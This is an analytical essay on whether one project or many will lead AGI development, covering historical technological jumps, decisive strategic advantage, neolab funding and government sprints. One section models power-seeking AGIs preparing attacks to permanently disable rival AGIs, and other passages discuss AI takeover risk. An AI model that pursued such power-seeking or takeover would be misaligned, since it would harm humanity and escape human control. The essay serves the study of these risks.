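AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found that 20 of 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. The chance that a typical technology will jump in a given decade must be far lower, because the researchers looked for cases that might contain jumps and some of the trends run for centuries. AI Impacts describes the base rate as extremely low and finds none of the usual arguments for a large jump around AGI convincing, although it treats the question as open.

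The size of a jump also depends on which trend people expected. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI progress is accelerating could likewise disagree about whether a new model is a jump.

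Some jumps occur when a technology crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. Intercontinental missiles cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone who watched the range and speed of rockets could have predicted this drop. Rivals may therefore have plenty of warning of a jump in one measure if they are following another.

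A jump also doesn't have to produce a long lead. Nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile are both among Grace's ten largest jumps. The first nuclear bombs had around 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight, while the best earlier explosives had about twice. In Bostrom's list of races, the second country was 49 months behind with the bomb and 4 months behind with the missile. These lags are no longer than those for the technologies on his list that are not among Grace's ten. Bostrom suggests this may be partly because showing that an invention works can encourage others to develop it.

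The American nuclear monopoly did not lead to world domination. One participant in Grace's reading group thought it could have if the United States had attacked Soviet cities in the first year, when it had a few bombs. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. A few months' lead in AI could matter more than four years' lead in nuclear weapons, because a good enough AI, unlike a bomb, can help to design its successor.

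There are several arguments that AGI would be an exception to the low base rate of large jumps. One is that intelligence may be simple, so a single discovery could supply most of it. Such a keystone discovery would leave rivals no period in which they could catch up through spending alone. AI Impacts responds that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare.

Another argument for a sudden jump is that the developer of the first AGI could immediately run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts thinks this argument is confused. Any software company can copy its product, but the copies usually replace slightly worse software that is already running everywhere. Copying would make an existing jump bigger, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

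The most serious of the three arguments is that AI could improve AI. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a jump, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but it might look much like one from outside. AI Impacts was sceptical because feedback loops are common and very few come to dominate the world, but said quantitative models could change its mind. In one such model, by Davidson, significantly superhuman AI follows within a year of AI that can do every human job, according to Astral Codex Ten. Progress during that year is gradual, but the year is shorter than three of the six lags on Bostrom's list.

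### Whether a gradual race can have one winner

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could win even without a sudden jump in progress. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's view that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world at 30% or more.

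He argued from military history that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

Kokotajlo then argued that the leader would not have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use public discoveries, but each also keeps some of its own discoveries secret. The project with the most secrets has the most to work with, so it makes new discoveries faster and its advantage grows. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. Soviet spies had worked inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought that a secretive project could rely on money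 from investors or a parent company for about five years, since DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year.

He made an arithmetic error. He imagined a one-year lead that narrows to six months and compared this to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, six months would be equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his thirty-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

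Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a month. The leader is ten months ahead. If research becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 100 ideas a month, and the same secret ideas keep the leader only one month ahead. To stay ten months ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

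If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader's stock of ideas would grow fast enough to preserve its lead in time. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, however, it is as if most of the acceleration came from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance then increases only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

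He concluded that a single winner becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread. But he still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, and that such leads are reasonably common. He also thought that a corporation would probably get a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

His correction may go too far. When a commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas after all, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". Suppose the leader in the example doubles its secret ideas to 200 while research becomes ten times faster. Its lead falls from ten months to two. But if every 100 ideas double a group's capability, the doubling time falls from ten months to one, and the leader goes from twice to four times as capable as its rival. A lead in time loses value only if it shrinks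 by a larger factor than the doubling time.

Christiano thinks hoarding a new technology is usually a poor strategy. He wrote in Grace's reading group that a small group normally sells or leases such a technology, because it is more useful when more people use it. A group that keeps its technology to itself still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, so larger groups overtake it unless its advantage is enormous. Grace adds that AI could be far more capable than all of humanity without giving anybody a decisive advantage, as long as different parties control the copies.

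*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) raises the related objection that it is misleading to picture one firm building AGI alone, even if progress is rapid, because a developer needs capital, supply chains and customers. The post criticises *AI 2027* for giving its leading company practically unlimited capital and quickly growing revenue. If making money from AI is harder than the scenario assumes, laboratories cannot keep adding computing power for their own research, and progress slows.

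The revenue part of this argument looks weaker than it did in May 2025, because the leading companies' sales have since grown faster than superforecasters expected. Developers do depend on suppliers, but this does not show how many groups will be in contention. Many chip makers, power companies and investors could support a single developer, just as thousands of contractors can supply one army. The argument implies several groups only if suppliers prefer several customers, or if no developer can afford to outbid the rest.

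### When AI does the research

The same questions about secrecy and selling arise when AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of another, capability doubles with every six months of work at the old pace, and the leader is the first to get a new model that triples the speed of research. How its lead changes depends on when the follower gets an equally good model.

| The leader's new model | Lead in time | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
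|---|---|---|
| Does not exist yet | 6 months | 2 times |
| Stays secret | 6 months | 8 times |
| Goes on sale after three months | 4 months | 4 times |
| Goes on sale at once | 2 months | 2 times |

If the model stays secret, the follower needs six months to build its own. In that time the leader does eighteen months of work at the old pace, and the follower, now equally fast, needs another six months to do the same work. If the model goes on sale immediately, both laboratories triple their speed together, and the follower can make up its original deficit in two months.

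In this example, automated research never lengthens the lead in time, but it widens the gap in capability unless the leader sells its model immediately. The lead in time could also grow if the follower gains less from automation, perhaps because it has fewer chips. If the follower's model only doubled its research speed, the follower would need nine months to cover the leader's eighteen months of work.

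The METR report that led one of Lifland's colleagues to shorten his forecast in 2026 is evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, but it does not establish whether Anthropic's lead over its rivals is growing. A speed-up at one company would fit every row of the table except the first, because the effect on the lead also depends on how much its rivals have sped up and whose models they use.

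Theft could narrow a lead even if the leader sells nothing. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI laboratories believe the Chinese state has probably already penetrated those laboratories. This is hearsay, but it is hard to reconcile with his assumption in 2019 that a leading project could keep its secrets for years. Stolen models would help only the rivals with good spies, so theft might keep two groups level while the others drop out. In the same interview, he describes a future in which one to five companies each run perhaps a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, so that about ten artificial minds decide almost everything.

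### Attack, defence and lag

A group could drop out of contention because it falls too far behind or because a rival attacks it. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between AGIs that pursue their own goals and seek power, and ask whether one or several will survive.

In the simplest version, the first AGI prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, and the second prepares a defence. Let *A* be the time needed to prepare the attack, *D* the time needed to prepare the defence, and *L* the second AGI's lag. A single AGI is left if

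*A* < *L* + *D*.

The duration of takeoff is the same for both AGIs, so it cancels out of the condition. If the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3, a single survivor is almost certain. If the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, the chance of a single survivor is about 0.3%.

This contradicts Bostrom's view that a takeoff which accelerates towards the end favours the leader, because in the model the success of an attack depends only on whether it comes in time, whatever the relative capability of the two AGIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a more realistic model might make the chance of success depend on capability, in which case the shape of takeoff would matter again.

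Pace can still matter in the simple model if it does not affect all three times equally. Suppose an attack takes twelve months to prepare, a defence takes six and the lag is three. The defence is ready after nine months, before the attack, so both AGIs survive. If progress makes everything four times faster, the outcome is the same. But if attacks and defences become four times faster while the lag stays at three months, the attack takes three months and the defence is ready after four and a half, so the first AGI wins. The lag might well be the slowest of the three to shrink if it depends on how quickly people can raise money and build data centres.

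Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect lags to be shorter when more projects are trying to build AGI, and longer when capability improves in unpredictable jumps. A larger number of AGIs also makes it harder for one to win everything, since it has to defeat every rival and divide its resources among the attacks. If each attack had an independent 80% chance of success, an AGI would have a 64% chance of defeating two rivals but only a 4% chance of defeating fourteen. Real attacks would probably not be independent, because one flaw in widely used software could expose everyone.

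The paper tentatively concludes that humanity would be safer with several surviving AGIs than with one. Suppose each AGI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If only one survives, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth should share human values, and people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The main danger is that the AGIs would fight long wars with humans as bystanders.

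This argument needs a fairly large number of AGIs that succeed or fail independently. If each has a 10% chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three AGIs and 79% with fifteen. If every developer uses the same training methods, they could all make the same mistake, and the chance would stay close to 10% however many AGIs there were. Even if one of the fifteen were friendly, it might not be able to protect anyone from the other fourteen.

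Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also doubt that encouraging more groups to build AGI would make people safer overall. With more groups, humanity would be less likely to decide never to build power-seeking AGI, and a dangerous one would be harder to find and disable in time.

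## How belief in near-term AGI brings in private money and new companies

Most people with money to invest cannot judge AI research. They start to take AGI seriously when something surprises them, such as a machine doing a job they thought only people could do. They then offer money, and researchers leave their employers to found companies with it. The sums those companies raise can persuade other investors to back other researchers.

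### The Sputnik moment

Ben Goertzel called the first step in this chain an "AGI Sputnik moment" in a 2011 interview, according to LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment*. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 convinced the public that spaceflight was practical, and years of government spending followed. Goertzel thought an impressive demonstration could do the same for AGI, though he did not assume that governments would pay. He hoped it would bring money to OpenCog, his own project, and expected the new funding to put AGI research ahead of rival approaches such as brain simulation.

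Goertzel and Pitt concluded that regulation would come too late after such a moment, because the benefits of AGI would be obvious and development would move faster than any negotiation. They thought a failed ban could be worse than none, because it would move the work to countries that cared less about safety. They also doubted that a ban could succeed before the moment, since early AI would already be useful and nobody could draw a clear line between ordinary AI and AGI. They thought governments might have time to agree on treaties only if the demonstration turned out to be misleading and progress then stalled.

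The argument is strongest if AGI follows soon after the demonstration. If progress is gradual, the public may be convinced many years before AGI arrives, and slow negotiations might still finish in time.

Few new groups entered the field immediately after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, although the release is the obvious candidate for a Sputnik moment. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* describes a field that then looked largely settled. Training seemed too expensive for start-ups, a handful of companies employed most of the leading researchers, and each of the big cloud companies had chosen a laboratory to back. The venture firm calls OpenAI and Anthropic the "existence proofs" for the start-ups that came later. Investors may have needed to see one research laboratory become a large business before funding another.

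### How far belief had moved by late 2026

Published forecasts are a convenient measure of belief because they commit people to dates. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

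Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast much more in November, when they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's findings implied that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been otherwise. In August, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. They published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors. They also could not say with much confidence why the earlier model had been wrong.

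Other people changed their minds in the same weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees a risk of AI taking over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* tracks the views of laboratory heads over a longer period. In autumn 2024, Demis Hassabis thought AGI could be as little as ten years away; by June 2026, he thought it was "only a few years out". The article describes such executives as too optimistic but still puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

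None of these forecasters decides where much capital goes, but the same expectations now reach investors directly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In it, the company tells prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when AI roughly doubles the company's fastest earlier pace. Companies can be sued for misleading statements in such filings, so this is probably better evidence of what Anthropic believes than an interview would be.

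Investors' own beliefs are harder to measure. The high prices they pay for AI companies are weak evidence that they expect AGI soon, because an investor who thinks AGI very unlikely could still pay a high price for a small chance of a very large return. Suppose that winning the race is worth $10 trillion in five years and the discount rate is 10%. A laboratory with a 0.5% chance of winning would then be worth about $30 billion today, ignoring its later costs. At a discount rate of 30%, the chance would have to be a little over 1% for the same valuation.

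### The neolab wave

A neolab is a research-first AI start-up that raises large sums before it has a product or revenue. Radical Ventures, which invests in AI companies, counted more than 40 that had raised a combined $40 billion in three years. Leonis Capital, a San Francisco venture firm, has a larger count. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025) describes Leonis's $25 million fund as an effort to find the next OpenAI, so Leonis also has a stake in the subject.

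新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* ("When valuations become a recruiting tool", 2026) contains a Chinese translation of the Leonis report. Leonis counted 119 neolabs that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024. The translation's introduction describes a neolab as a company that trains its own models to test a technical idea, gathers people, chips and money first, and leaves products for later. Leonis's list is somewhat broader, since it includes the French developer Mistral, which has about $400 million in annual revenue. Differences in definition probably explain much of the gap between the two investors' totals.

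The 119 neolabs have raised an average of about $800 million each, which is a huge sum for a company with nothing to sell but small for one trying to build AGI. If serious entry cost $20 billion, as in the earlier illustration, their combined funding would pay for fewer than five entrants.

The valuations of some new AI companies have risen very fast. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab then less than a year old, raised $180 million in January 2026. By October it had raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its January valuation, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). It still had no product on sale. Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, left Google to found Discovery Loop, which planned to raise $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion.

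The data firm IT Juzi counted at least nine AI companies that reached a valuation of $1 billion within six months of their founding in 2026. Its article on 虎嗅网, *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) (roughly, "A hundred days after leaving the tech giants, they became unicorns"), argues that investors based their decisions on the founders' past careers, because most of the companies had no revenue to examine. One company, founded by Lin Junyang, who had led Alibaba's Qwen models, announced a valuation of $2 billion when it was about three months old. The count is a little generous. Atoms, for example, did not disclose its valuation and combined several older businesses, one of them already worth $15 billion in 2022.

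### Founding a company because of a rival

Some founders enter because they distrust the people who might otherwise build AGI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in an email that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement that December was more diplomatic, calling for a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

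Altman wrote the email in private, before OpenAI had anything to sell, so he had less reason to make his motives look good than a chief executive addressing the public. But he was writing to a possible donor who was known to worry about Google, and he may have chosen the argument to suit that donor.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In its first funding announcement, the company emphasised research into reliable and steerable AI and did not attack OpenAI. Dario Amodei explained the departure more directly in 2024, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. His explanation is evidence of a serious disagreement, but it is not a claim that OpenAI's success would be a disaster.

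In a Fox News interview in April 2023, Musk accused OpenAI of training its AI to lie and promised a competitor that would seek the truth, which became xAI. He had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, so a personal grievance could also explain the statement.

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, seven months after he took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Kotite and Rosenberg, in *Radical Reads*, quote the company's aim as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The announcement also promised to protect the company's work from short-term commercial pressure. That promise reads like a criticism of the existing laboratories, though the announcement named none of them.

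Distrust therefore seems to have been a real motive in at least some of these cases, though nobody can measure how much ambition also contributed. This motive depends on believing that AGI is near, since a researcher who thinks it is fifty years away has little reason to care which company leads today. Distrust can also keep adding groups, because each new laboratory trains people who may later fall out with its leaders. Altman wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to Google, and within nine years people who had helped build OpenAI had founded three more laboratories.

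A founder who distrusts the large laboratories can start a different kind of company. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, left in 2025 and started River AI. He argues that AI should belong to its users rather than to the laboratories that train it. River AI helps other companies adapt freely available models, so it does not count as another group competing to build AGI.

### Revenue, cheap money and scarce researchers

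Ordinary business reasons could explain much of this investment without any belief in AGI. 80,000 Hours notes that the leading models already earn enough to pay for a $10 billion training run. This explains why investors fund OpenAI and Anthropic, but it explains less about the neolabs, since only 16 of the 119 on Leonis's list disclose any revenue. The neolabs' valuations also don't follow revenue closely. For example, Mistral and the robotics company Skild were each valued at $14 billion, although Skild had disclosed only $30 million in revenue.

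Investors may instead be betting on future revenue. Leonis argues that AI breakthroughs, unlike those in most expensive technology, can reach paying customers within months. An investor who hopes to find the next Anthropic might therefore fund a neolab without having any opinion about AGI. This explanation fits Safe Superintelligence poorly. The company said in its first announcement that it would sell nothing before superintelligence, and investors still valued it at $32 billion within a year.

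Low interest rates are a less convincing explanation, because the wave began while the Federal Reserve's main rate was above 5%, its highest level in two decades. But AI itself has given some investors unusually easy access to money. The chip maker Nvidia owns shares in 34 of the 119 neolabs, more than any venture firm. It can gain even if a neolab never builds AGI, as long as the neolab buys chips.

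Competition for researchers probably explains more. Leonis estimates that perhaps a few thousand people could credibly lead the training of a model near the frontier. Their current employers may offer them tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to stay. A start-up can compete by offering shares, which are worth more on paper if investors have just agreed to a high valuation. A high valuation can therefore help a start-up hire the researchers whose work is supposed to justify it.

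A team with scarce skills also limits how much investors can lose. Leonis points to Inflection, Adept and Character, which struggled to continue alone but whose people remained valuable to larger companies. SAP, the German software company, bought another neolab, Prior Labs. An investor who expects a sale like this can reasonably back a neolab that has almost no chance of reaching AGI first.

But researchers' pay depends partly on belief in near-term AGI. A large company that expected AI to remain an ordinary software product would be unlikely to offer one employee $100 million, unless it thought that employee could bring in a great deal of revenue. So by bidding up pay, a few large companies that believe AGI is near can influence investors who have never thought much about it.

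Many investors' time horizons suggest they do not share the November forecast. The venture firm NEA, which has funded several neolabs, expects to wait five to seven years for a commercial signal (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026, *The Neolab Wild West*). If AI can outperform top experts at almost everything before 2028, investing in a neolab in 2026 on that schedule makes sense only if the neolab can find a buyer before that happens or still earn money afterwards.

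### How many neolabs are trying to build AGI

Leonis sorted its 119 neolabs by how much their research costs to test and how quickly it could earn money.

| Cost of testing the research | Speed of earning money | Neolabs | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Slow | 60 | 60% |
| High | Fast | 24 | 30% |
| Low | Fast | 26 | 8% |
| Low | Slow | 9 | 2% |

The first row includes the companies that want to build superintelligence before selling anything, makers of humanoid robots, and laboratories that search for drugs and new materials. The second row includes developers of general models and companies that build autonomous weapons or programming tools. Most AGI projects are therefore probably among the 84 neolabs in these two rows, but many of them are doing something else.

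IT Juzi's nine companies give a rough idea of the proportion. Three of them, Atoms, AGILINK and Kunlunxing, work on robots or machinery. AGILINK makes robotic hands and was the only one of the nine already making a profit. Another three, including River AI, want to make AI more personal or easier to customise.

The remaining three have the aims closest to AGI. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, hopes to build fairly general intelligent systems within three to five years. LeCun has long argued that language models are the wrong route, so his company is partly a bet that the present leaders will get stuck. Recursive Superintelligence, which has fewer than 30 people and a valuation of $4.65 billion, wants AI to improve itself without human researchers. Lin's company lists frontier research and AI agents among its aims. If the same share of all 119 neolabs, one in three, had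 similar aims, there would be about 40, but these nine companies are unusually famous and therefore a poor sample. Few of the 40 would get near the leading tier.

Investors' categories can make the number of groups competing to build AGI look larger than it is. Joshi and colleagues value AI research laboratories at $1.68 trillion in total and put 93.6% of that in "frontier generalists". OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence account for almost all of that share, but the category also includes AI21 Labs, which sells tools for summarising and rewriting text. NEA, which has an interest in promoting new AI companies because it invests in them, expects the best opportunities for them to be in specialised fields such as materials and biology, where general developers have less data. Founders who follow this advice will increase the number of neolabs but not the number of groups competing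 to build AGI.

Start-ups can also change their aims. A specialised laboratory might turn to AGI if its methods turn out to work on a wide range of problems, and a company that set out to build AGI might settle for selling software when money runs short.

### How entry feeds belief and speed

A new company can make investors more confident before it has produced anything. Biotechnology investors can wait for clinical trial results, and software investors can look at sales. Leonis finds no comparable public test for neolabs, so investors rely partly on who has joined a company and how quickly its valuation has risen. Enthusiasm in one funding round then gives investors a reason to pay more in the next.

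If investment in neolabs attracts more investment, the total could depend heavily on the strength of that effect. If each dollar neolabs raise leads other investors to add 50 cents, an initial $10 billion would eventually become $20 billion. At 80 cents, it would become $50 billion. At a dollar or more, investment would grow until investors ran out of money or something else stopped them. Nobody has measured this effect, so these numbers are only illustrative.

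New groups can also speed up AI progress by trying ideas that the large laboratories have neglected, and some sell the results. Flapping Airplanes wants to train models with less data and computing power and to get more work out of each chip. Asher Spector, one of its founders, told Bloomberg that the company eventually plans to sell this technology to other AI companies. If it succeeds, its customers might reach AGI sooner, even if Flapping Airplanes never tries to build AGI. Their progress could then convince more investors that AGI is near.

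This second effect has limits. A researcher who leaves Google to found a start-up is no longer helping Google, and the start-up may spend its first year rebuilding tools that Google already had. New groups also compete with existing ones for chips. Nexithon Technologies' *DeepSeek Closed a $15 Billion Round and Still Rations Tokens* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer had just completed the country's largest AI funding round but still had to limit use of its app because it lacked computing power. When progress is limited by the supply of chips, more money may do little except raise their price.

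A loss of confidence would reverse this process. If each dollar invested attracts another 80 cents, withdrawing $10 billion would eventually reduce investment in neolabs by $50 billion. Investors can refuse a price abruptly. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sought a valuation of about $50 billion in late 2025, roughly four times its previous one, and could not complete the round. Leonis thinks the gap had more to do with investors' mood than with any public change in the company's research.

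Investors could also lose confidence without doubting that AGI is near, for example if they expect governments or voters to prevent AI companies from profiting. In September 2026, *Bloomberg Finds That the AI Industry's Finances Are a "Wobbly House of Cards"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that investors were worried because most leading laboratories wanted to slow down. In November, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost about $1.8 trillion after votes on data centres, according to a headline in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). METR published its report on Anthropic the same week, so companies that might build AGI were losing value while forecasters were becoming more convinced that it was near.

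The number of groups would probably fall more slowly than their valuations. A neolab that has raised $1 billion and spends $250 million a year can continue for four years without raising more money. Neolabs without revenue would eventually have to close or sell themselves, and many of their researchers would return to large companies, which could then continue with fewer rivals.

Leonis expects investors to become more selective but does not predict a general collapse. Their confidence may be tested more severely around 2030, when 80,000 Hours expects spending on chips and research to stop growing at its present rate. If AI has not begun to sustain its own progress by then, progress will probably slow. Investors who had expected AGI within a few years would have to decide whether to wait, and governments might get the extra time that Goertzel and Pitt thought a treaty would require.

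## How belief in near-term AGI brings in governments

Unlike investors, officials who come to believe that AGI is near do not have to earn a return. But they are unlikely to launch a huge AGI project of their own unless they also believe that public money would bring AGI much closer.

### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), asked how anyone could tell that AGI was within reach of a project like the Manhattan Project. Their answer depends on the "surface area" of a research problem, meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them all at once. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of insights from a few exceptional thinkers, so hiring a thousand more scientists hardly helps. If the surface area is large, the remaining tasks are well defined, and a government can speed up progress by paying for more people and equipment.

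Even if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935. The science was too immature for anyone to know what to pay for. By 1942, building a bomb had become a list of tasks, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, that teams could work on in parallel.

Levin and Maas call the equivalent stage for AGI the runway. At this stage, the main theoretical discoveries are complete, and massive funding could finish the rest within a few years. A "sprint" down the runway would shorten a wait of more than a decade to perhaps three and a half years, as in the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, as in the Apollo programme. A state could do this by quietly funding existing companies, without building a secret laboratory. The number of competing groups would then stay the same, but some would have government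 backing.

Levin and Maas described three possible situations. In 2020, they thought it most likely that a runway lay ahead, but that researchers still had to make some basic discoveries to reach it. Alternatively, the field might already have been on the runway without most people realising it. If much larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, were enough for AGI, a rich state could have overtaken OpenAI by outspending it. The third possibility was that there was no runway, because AGI would come from one last discovery that was cheap to apply to existing systems.

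They doubted the last possibility because the atomic bomb, the moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the largest physics experiments all needed engineering on a huge scale. This is weak evidence, since they chose these examples for their size, and a list chosen that way would leave out discoveries that needed little money.

If progress is gradual, a government that starts late might still catch up, because it can pay for the work it has missed. Spending could not make up for a key discovery that only a rival has made, so sudden progress could exclude governments as well as start-ups.

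### What a sprint would cost

The Manhattan and Apollo projects each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak. Levin and Maas calculated that the same share in 2020 would be about $80 billion a year. Building the Large Hadron Collider cost an average of $475 million a year, and the International Space Station $11–15 billion a year. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost about $12 million. Levin and Maas concluded that private companies effectively could not afford a sprint to AGI, and that only a few of the world's richest states could attempt one.

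Companies have since passed that level of spending. Microsoft announced in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year. In February 2026, Amazon told investors that it planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year. Economic growth has raised 0.4% of American GDP to roughly $125 billion, but Amazon's figure is still higher.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the Manhattan Project had one purpose, while Amazon's total includes warehouses, as well as data centres that mostly serve customers who are not trying to build AGI. Even so, a government can no longer count on outspending everyone else. It is more likely to affect the race through its control of law, electricity, secrets and chips, which could determine which existing company leads without adding another group.

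### Why officials could change their minds suddenly

Governments find it fairly easy to support cooperation while AGI seems distant, because breaking an agreement would gain them little in the near term. Levin and Maas think this early support could give people a false sense of security. Officials in effect keep asking whether enough money would get their country to AGI within a few years, which becomes possible only once the missing basic discoveries are made.

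Suppose a government values AGI at $10 trillion and a four-year sprint costs $320 billion. The sprint is worthwhile if it raises the country's chance of getting AGI by at least 3.2 percentage points. It might raise that chance by 0.1 points before the runway and by 30 points on the runway. A single research result could therefore move the best budget from almost nothing to $80 billion a year, and the government would have little reason to choose an amount in between.

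A government must also consider what its rivals will conclude from the same evidence. Levin and Maas imagine officials who reason that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side" and start at once. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races even though neither wanted AGI for conquest and both would prefer that nobody raced.

Belief that AGI is near can bring in governments even when it is wrong. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued what Levin and Maas say would now be called AGI. DARPA had misjudged how close the field was to that goal. If a government made the same mistake with a much larger programme, a rival might not know it was a mistake and could not safely wait to find out.

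A mistaken belief that a runway exists could also spread between governments. Levin and Maas advise observers to watch for unusual behaviour by well-informed companies and states, and to ask what those actors know. Foreign governments can follow this advice too. A government that sees its rival start a sprint may take that as evidence of a runway, much as investors take other investors' money as evidence.

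Officials might change course less abruptly than this if progress is gradual. Legislatures take months to approve large budgets, and an unsure government can begin with a smaller programme. The argument for a sudden change is strongest if one or two discoveries complete the list of tasks, and weaker if AI keeps improving with scale.

### The six signs in 2026

Levin and Maas proposed six signs that the field is close to a runway:

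1. Researchers can list the sub-problems that, once solved, would add up to AGI.
2. They know how much progress a given amount of computing, data or other resources will buy.
3. Progress depends more on capital than on scarce talent.
4. Several promising approaches can proceed in parallel.
5. Experiments give results quickly.
6. Laboratories and governments start to behave as if a runway exists.

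Some of the people working on AGI say the list of sub-problems is clearer than it was in 2020, when almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI is "confident we know how to build AGI". Altman has an interest in investors believing this, and sceptics such as Yann LeCun disagree.

Developers know that more computing power tends to produce better models, but they do not know how much would produce AGI. Even specialist forecasters had not expected the speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026. A government trying to divide its budget sensibly between chips, data and researchers would have little more information than these developers and forecasters.

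The third sign is easier to see. Spending on data centres has grown enormously, though the huge pay offers to individual researchers suggest that talent still matters. There are also many approaches to try in parallel, including those of the neolabs.

Feedback is fast in software, where AI now does part of the research. It is slower in robotics, because a robot has to move through the real world and an experiment can take as long as the task. AGI as defined here only has to do cognitive work, so slow robotics may not delay it much.

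Levin and Maas argued in 2020 that technology companies would be investing far more if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was close enough to reach with an all-out effort. Companies are now investing far more, which looks like a strong sign that they believe AGI is that close, but revenue from ordinary AI products could also explain the spending.

Governments have given more mixed signals. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* treats an abrupt turn towards nationalist policy as a possible clue that a government expects AGI soon. In late 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American "super intelligence" technology, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). During the same days, the board of the chip maker Nvidia fired its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reinstated him 11 days later after "input from senior levels"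 of the government. President Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should return. This is modest evidence that Washington expects AGI soon, because officials who cared only about chip exports or the stock market might have done the same.

### State programmes and proposals

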